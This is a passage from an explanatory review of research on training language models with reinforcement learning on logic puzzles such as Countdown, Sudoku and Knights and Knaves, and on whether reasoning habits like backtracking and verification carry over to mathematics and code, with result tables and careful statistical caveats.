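Transfer also depends on the difficulty of the training data. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on all their mathematics data and another on only the harder problems. The second copy scored 5.9 points higher than the first on AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, and it did better on one of two table tests and worse on the other. When Liu and colleagues varied the difficulty of UltraLogic's logic tasks, the 8B model did best in mathematics after training on easy tasks, and the 14B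 model did best after training on medium ones.

Differences in difficulty also make it hard to compare puzzle types. Li and colleagues' models nearly mastered Knights and Knaves but still failed most zebra puzzles after training on logic grids. If training on Knights and Knaves improves mathematical performance more, that may be because the models could learn to solve it. A fair comparison would use puzzles that the model solves at similar rates before training.

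### Does variety matter more than the type of puzzle?

In the abstract of UltraLogic, Liu and colleagues call task variety "the primary driver" of better reasoning. None of their experiments tests this, because every training run used 50 kinds of task. The appendix only adds detail on the difficulty and reward experiments. The claim may be true, but it needs evidence from elsewhere.

The best test comes from Zeng and colleagues, who trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of task from their collection, then tested them on 2,500 problems of 50 other kinds. All four models scored better on the unfamiliar tasks after training on more kinds. One was an ordinary 7B base model and the others were 1.5B models already trained in reasoning, so the result doesn't depend on a single starting model.

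That test measures transfer to other generated tasks, not to ordinary mathematics or code. Zeng and colleagues also trained the model ProRL-1.5B-v2 on all 400 of their tasks, which raised its average on six tests of mathematics, code and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing the model's original training added only 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computation. The new tasks clearly helped, but the comparison changed the whole dataset and adjusted the difficulty during training, so the gain can't all be attributed to variety. The 400 tasks also include integration and other mathematics.

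The choice of tasks in a small training set can also affect the result. In He and colleagues' experiment, training on 25 task generators worked slightly better than training on 100. *InternBootcamp* (2025), a collection of 704 tasks, reduces this effect by averaging results over four different sets of eight tasks at its smallest training size. In earlier experiments, its team found that training on more than 100 tasks improved general reasoning more than training on mathematics or code alone.

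Variety seems to help less with mathematics. *Enigmata* has 36 kinds of puzzle, but in Yang and colleagues' runs, training on it raised MATH-500 scores slightly less than training on Knights and Knaves alone. Training on both of Li and colleagues' puzzle sets was no better for MATH-500 than training on the better one alone. Wong and colleagues' combined run had the highest mathematics average, but it may also have had the most data.

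Training a model on a mixture of tasks is often safer than training it on each in turn. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* reports that an even mixture beat a staged curriculum with the same training budget. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of mathematics, science and Knights and Knaves reached 95.4% on Knights and Knaves, compared with 88.1% for training on those puzzles alone. Training on science, then mathematics, then the puzzles reached only 63.8%. The mixture did worse on mathematics, however, scoring 80.4% on MATH-500 compared with 84.0% for the best sequence.

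### Does any ranking hold across models?

The most consistent ranking, though not a perfect one, is that Knights and Knaves helps with mathematics at least as much as zebra-style puzzles. Knights and Knaves led in Wong and colleagues' experiment by both ways of counting, and led clearly for Li and colleagues' Instruct model. For Li and colleagues' base model, zebra-style puzzles led by three questions on MATH-500. The comparison covers only three models, two of which share the same pretraining, with one run for each puzzle.

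Other rankings change with model size. In *PuzzleCraft*, the 7B model scored higher on the image tests when trained on Jigsaw alone than on the mixture (67.8% vs. 67.0%), but the 3B model scored higher with the mixture (60.4% vs. 59.2%).

The model family may matter even more. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3B models on the same generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry exercises. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH test and the Llama model gained 1.1, even though the Llama model trained for longer (800 steps, compared with 600). No comparison between puzzle types used a model known to be from outside the Qwen family.

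## What does a model carry over from puzzles to other problems?

Sudoku contains no algebra or geometry, so if training on it improves a model's mathematics by more than a tidier answer format would, the model has probably carried over habits such as checking results or abandoning approaches that fail. Researchers count how often these habits appear in the model's written reasoning. The habits do appear in its mathematical work after puzzle training, but it is much less certain that they cause the higher scores.

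### Habits that help a model learn

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tried to explain why Qwen models often gain more from reinforcement learning than Llama models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown for 250 steps with the same settings. Both started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama about 30%.

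The team had GPT-4o-mini count four habits in the responses:

- verification, such as comparing a result with the target
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, such as aiming for a useful intermediate number
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before training, Qwen used all four behaviors more often than Llama did, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Qwen's accuracy rose as it verified and backtracked more often.

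Llama and Qwen can differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues also taught the habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used chosen combinations of habits, then trained the models to imitate 1,000 examples of one combination before reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, Llama's accuracy stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone didn't help. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

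When the examples contained all four habits, backtracking and verification became more common during reinforcement learning, while the other two faded. Counting words can miss a habit. For example, late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

Every combination included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether the other habits would have been enough without it. Gandhi and colleagues also report reinforcement learning results only for Countdown. The only transfer they found was in the opposite direction, from mathematics to a puzzle. After further training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four habits, Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen. The same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits helped little.

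### How much backtracking should the examples contain?

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, used search programs to write worked solutions with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good position. Three models imitated these solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Puzzle and wrong turns per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
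|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown, 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown, 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Countdown, 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Sudoku, 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku, 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Sudoku, 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

All three models did best on Countdown with one wrong turn, and so did a fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, in a later test. Sudoku needed five or ten. On an easier task, completing patterns in a single row of cells, the models did best with none. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles require more backtracking. Three tasks are limited evidence for a general rule, and the two zeros in the Sudoku rows suggest that a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the number of wrong turns.

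The finding that wrong examples work as well as right ones holds only when the reasoning is about the puzzle in the prompt. In a separate test, a model's own failed solutions were still useful examples to imitate on most tasks. But when the team paired each puzzle with the solution to a different one, later training made almost no progress.

Reinforcement learning can also change a search method that a model has copied. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a model learned to imitate a search program's complete record of attempts at Countdown. After GRPO, the model's number of mistakes per puzzle no longer matched the program's.

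Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, trained models on Countdown with three numbers and tested whether the habits they taught carried over to other tasks. They needed no stronger model as a teacher, because the model attempted each puzzle 64 times and commented on its own attempts. The team kept the comments that judged an attempt correctly, then joined wrong and right attempts into one text that always ended with a right one. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in percent. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

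| Test | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Habits first, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 4 to 6 numbers | 1.9 | 15.8 | 25.1 |
| Multiplication, 2 to 5 digits | 29.8 | 24.4 | 35.0 |
| GSM8K | 59.2 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.7 | 62.6 | 60.8 |

Teaching the model the habits before reinforcement learning helped with harder Countdown puzzles and with long multiplication. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score by 8.5 points, and teaching the habits first added only another half point. So the habits can't explain most of the gain on GSM8K.

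A model can also carry over the habit of checking without the ability to check well. On three-number Countdown, the trained model's checks identified correct answers with an F1 score of 0.96. On three-digit multiplication, it still checked its answers nearly twice per problem, but the F1 score fell to 0.35. Checking a product means redoing the multiplication, which is harder than the simple arithmetic needed to check a Countdown answer.

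### From grid puzzles to olympiad problems

The most detailed study of what carries over to mathematics is by Maniparambil and colleagues. It is also the main puzzle-only experiment on a model from outside the Qwen family. They started from OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and used four of Simon Tatham's puzzles:

- In Bridges, the solver joins islands so that each has the required number of bridges.
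- Pattern is another name for Nonogram.
- In Undead, the solver places monsters so that the right number are visible along lines of sight, some of which bend at mirrors.
- In Galaxies, the solver divides a grid into symmetrical regions.

The untrained model solved none of the test puzzles, so the team first trained it to imitate DeepSeek Reasoner's checked solutions. They then used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. GRPO had been unstable in trial runs with responses of this length, up to 28,000 tokens. The total reward combined the binary and completeness rewards with a small format reward.

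The team started two separate runs from the imitation stage, one with this ordinary reward and one with an added bonus for unusual correct solutions. OlymMATH-Hard is a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and OlymMATH-Easy is its easier companion. Scores are percentages, and the puzzle scores are for single attempts.

| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Ordinary reward | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
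| Bridges | 0.0 | 28.0 | 79.5 | 46.0 |
| Pattern | 0.0 | 34.3 | 53.5 | 66.7 |
| Undead | 0.0 | 22.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Galaxies | 0.0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| OlymMATH-Easy, pass@32 | 33.9 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 9.4 | 27.0 | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| AIME 2025, pass@32 | 34.0 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.7 |

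The bonus run did better on the hardest mathematics but worse on puzzles overall, mainly because of its Bridges results. Skill at the training puzzles and transfer to mathematics therefore don't have to rise together.

### Labelling the steps

To find out how the reasoning had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues split each response into pieces of about 80 to 250 tokens, at paragraph breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They sorted the pieces into nine categories: plan, set up, enumerate, hypothesize, compute, check, backtrack, summarize and other. They first used two language models to label a sample, refining the instructions until the models' labels matched on 86% of the pieces. They then trained a small classifier on 35,000 labelled pieces and used it to label the rest. Measured against the labels on which the two models matched, the classifier's F1 score, averaged over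 the nine categories, was 0.80.

The untrained model's responses to OlymMATH-Hard averaged 2.8 labelled steps. After the model was trained to imitate examples that contained only puzzles, its responses averaged 19.6 steps, including hypotheses and backtracking, which had been almost absent. The model had therefore carried a style of reasoning into mathematics, though not in full, since backtracking made up 11.3% of its steps on puzzles but only 0.9% on mathematics.

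The next table gives averages per response on OlymMATH-Hard. The longest chain is the longest unbroken run of steps that set up, compute or check something.

| Measure | Untrained | Imitation | Ordinary reward | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesize steps | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtrack steps | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Longest chain | 1.39 | 3.17 | 6.63 | 4.14 |

With the ordinary reward, the longest chain doubled in length, while hypothesizing fell by about 70% and backtracking by 80%. The same pattern appeared on AIME 2025 and OlymMATH-Easy. On the training puzzles, hypothesizing and backtracking both fell by 95% or more within 20 steps.

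In the longer chains, the model mostly worked more thoroughly on the same idea. One problem was to find the smallest number ω that makes an equation solvable. The model used the same substitution before and after reinforcement learning, and reached the right answer, 7/12, both times. The earlier version stopped after one check, while the later version caught its own mistake and tested a smaller value to confirm that it failed.

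Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the other habits faded because the model got better at choosing the right approach to a puzzle. Once its first approach usually works, searching for alternatives makes the response longer without raising the reward. On a hard mathematics problem, the first approach is often wrong, and the model then needs the habits it has lost.

### A bonus for unusual correct solutions

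The bonus uses a frozen copy of the model from the end of the imitation stage. Each token in a correct solution scores the negative logarithm of the probability that the frozen copy gave it. A token with a 50% probability scores 0.7, and one with a 1% probability scores 4.6. A solution's novelty score s is the average of its 100 highest token scores. An average over all 25,000 or so tokens would hardly differ between solutions, because most tokens are predictable in any solution.

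The program then compares the correct solutions to the same puzzle, whose novelty scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$R = R_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.1 \times \text{clip}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right)$$

The clip keeps the fraction between −2 and 2, so the bonus stays between −0.2 and 0.2. If three of eight rollouts are correct and have novelty scores of 5.0, 5.3 and 5.9, their bonuses are −0.11, −0.03 and +0.13. Wrong solutions get no bonus, however unusual they are.

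The small bonus can have a large effect on training, for the same reason that a small format reward can. If all eight rollouts are correct, a rollout with a bonus of +0.15 gets an advantage of about +1.5, which is more than a correct answer gets when half the group is wrong. Training therefore rewards only novelty on puzzles that the model has mastered, which might explain the lower score on Bridges.

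The bonus formula has no term for backtracking, but the run with the bonus kept backtracking at the level reached by imitation and recovered part of the lost hypothesizing. The team also tried the bonus on a smaller scale, along with several other methods. In those tests, it reached a pass@32 of 28% on OlymMATH-Hard, the same as a simpler bonus for randomness in the model's choice of tokens, but training was more stable.

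### How strong is the evidence?

Pass@32 rose from 16% to 36%, but the share of single attempts that succeeded rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%, a difference that a user who asks once would hardly notice.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole rise. Maniparambil and colleagues count 29 problems that only the final model solved and five that only the untrained model solved. (That is a net gain of 24, while the pass@32 scores differ by 20, so the two counts can't use exactly the same data.) The evidence for the bonus is weaker:

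| Solved at least once in 32 attempts by | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both runs | 20 |
| Only the run with the bonus | 16 |
| Only the run with the ordinary reward | 9 |
| Neither | 55 |

If the two runs were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time. The bonus run solved its 16 problems only 24 times in 512 attempts, or 1.5 times per problem. A model with that success rate would miss a given problem in all 32 attempts about a fifth of the time, so the ordinary run may have missed some of them by chance. There was only one full run of each kind, and the team picked the bonus run's checkpoint by its mathematics score, which tends to inflate the result.

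Most of the improvement on the easier tests came before reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, 39.1 of the 42.7 points gained in pass@32 came from imitating DeepSeek Reasoner, which had learned mathematics. The two reinforcement learning runs added about one problem each. On OlymMATH-Easy, the bonus run finished slightly below the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning on puzzles therefore made a visible difference mainly on OlymMATH-Hard, where rare successes most affect the number of problems solved.

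Backtracking is also only weakly linked to the bonus run's extra successes. On the 16 problems that only the bonus run solved, recovery patterns, in which the model hypothesizes and backtracks within a few steps, appeared in 3 of its 24 successful responses and 8 of its 488 failures. They were about eight times as common in the successes, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But 21 of the 24 successes had no such pattern, so these patterns can't account for most of the gain. Backtracking steps on their own were hardly more common in the successes (0.46 per response) than in all the run's attempts at those problems (0.43).

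The worked examples show both what recovery can do and how loosely the label fits. One problem asks for the minimum of

$$\frac{(2+5y)(3x+z)(x+3y)(2z+5)}{xyz}$$

for positive x, y and z. The model trained with the ordinary reward proved that the value is at least 480. It noticed that the conditions for reaching 480 contradict each other, but answered 480 anyway. The bonus model first assumed that all three variables were equal, which gave 784. It then found that this point wasn't a true minimum, dropped the assumption and reached the right answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

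In the other example, both models calculated that the angle between two lines has a cosine of −7/18. The right answer is the acute angle, whose cosine is +7/18. The bonus model backtracked three times, mostly to repeat the calculation in new coordinates, and got the same result each time. It finally chose the acute angle, partly because it wrongly took the angle between edges of a regular tetrahedron to be 54.7° instead of 60°. The classifier counted three retreats, but none of them found an error.

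### Deriving an answer or guessing it

A model can also learn a good method on its training problems and then abandon it on unfamiliar ones. Pang and Wang studied this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is given a function's output and has to find an input that produces it. Suppose a function takes two digits and outputs the difference between them twice. If the output is 22, the digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all valid inputs. The task is a constraint-satisfaction puzzle because each output digit restricts the input digits. The checker runs the function on every answer the model gives.

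Pang and Wang distinguish two strategies. In derivation, the model sets up equations and works out most of the digits from them. In enumeration, it guesses complete inputs and tests them one after another. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100.

The training tasks required two inputs and used outputs of four to six digits. On new functions of the same kind, the trained model got about 91% right and derived its answers 85% of the time. Harder versions required more inputs, longer outputs, or both. The largest change was to functions whose output differs in length from the input. On those, the model derived only 48% of its answers and accuracy fell to 6.0%. Most failures were loops in which it kept listing digits until it ran out of tokens.

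The model may have settled on a strategy before examining the problem. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict the strategy from the model's internal activations. The classifier beat a baseline that already accounted for the function and the test set, using activations from before the model had written any reasoning.

The remedy was to give half of the training tasks a single solution. On these tasks, a model that guesses five digits at random succeeds once in 100,000 tries, whereas a model can derive the answer directly. The new tasks were less like the test, which asks for several solutions, and they weren't consistently harder. Accuracy on familiar functions hardly changed. On the functions that change the length, the share of derived answers rose to 91.6% and accuracy rose to 25.2%. Over three pairs of runs, accuracy averaged 5.3% without the single-solution tasks and 21.7%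 with them. Adding more functions with several solutions didn't have this effect, so variety alone wasn't the cause.

Pang and Wang also tested both models on mathematics, with one answer per question. The percentages are theirs. The last row pools all the questions, based on each test's usual number of questions.

| Test | Questions | Untrained | Several-solution tasks | Both kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
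| MATH-500 | 500 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 75.8 |
| Minerva | 272 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Average of the six tests | | 35.1 | 35.9 | 39.8 |
| All questions pooled | 1,547 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 50.5 |

The average of the six tests rises by 4.7 points with both kinds of task, but most of that rise comes from three tests that have only 100 questions between them. If every question counts equally, the gain is 1.7 points, or 27 more correct answers. If two equally good models disagreed on one question in ten, their totals would typically differ by about 12, so a gain of 27 is suggestive but not conclusive. Pang and Wang use the scores to look at where the two models differ, and don't claim that their tasks are a good way to teach mathematics.

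One AIME problem is to find every number base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Both models set up the problem with algebra. The one trained on both kinds of task worked out that b + 7 must divide 56, checked all the divisors and found both bases, 21 and 49. The other rearranged the condition differently, checked only the divisors of 7 and missed 21. But the other model did better at dividing x⁶ − 3 by x + 1. It carried out all six steps correctly, while the model trained on both kinds of task lost track of the steps and answered 0. The team chose these examples from cases where the models disagreed, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how common it is.

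### Strategy and execution

Pang and Wang's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each ability contributed. If enumeration almost never succeeds on the functions that change the length, the first model got about 12.5% of its derived answers right (6.0 / 48) and the second about 27.5% (25.2 / 91.6). Derivation became almost twice as common and roughly twice as likely to succeed, so a better choice of strategy explains only about half of the improvement. Even the second model failed on nearly three-quarters of the tasks for which it correctly chose derivation.

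When three-quarters of the training tasks had a single solution, the model derived its answers more often than with an equal mix, but its accuracy was lower. In a sample of the harder tasks, execution errors such as faulty arithmetic rose from 24.2% of responses to 32.8%. In one case, the model set up the right equations for six digits, solved the first few, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and then gave two wrong answers.

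The model in Maniparambil and colleagues' ordinary run had the opposite weakness. It carried out its chosen approach at greater length but was less likely to reconsider it. Longer execution didn't help when the approach was wrong, and on OlymMATH-Hard the failed responses had longer reasoning chains than the successful ones. This pattern reversed in the run with the bonus.

In both experiments, training with a reward for the final answer strengthened whatever worked on the training puzzles. The model retained guessing as a fallback where guesses were sometimes right, and stopped looking for alternatives where its first idea usually worked. The choice of puzzle therefore affects which habits can carry over. 4×4 Sudokus never require trial and error, so training on them does little to encourage a model to change its approach. Larger boards that do require it should encourage that habit, but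 only while they are still difficult for the model.
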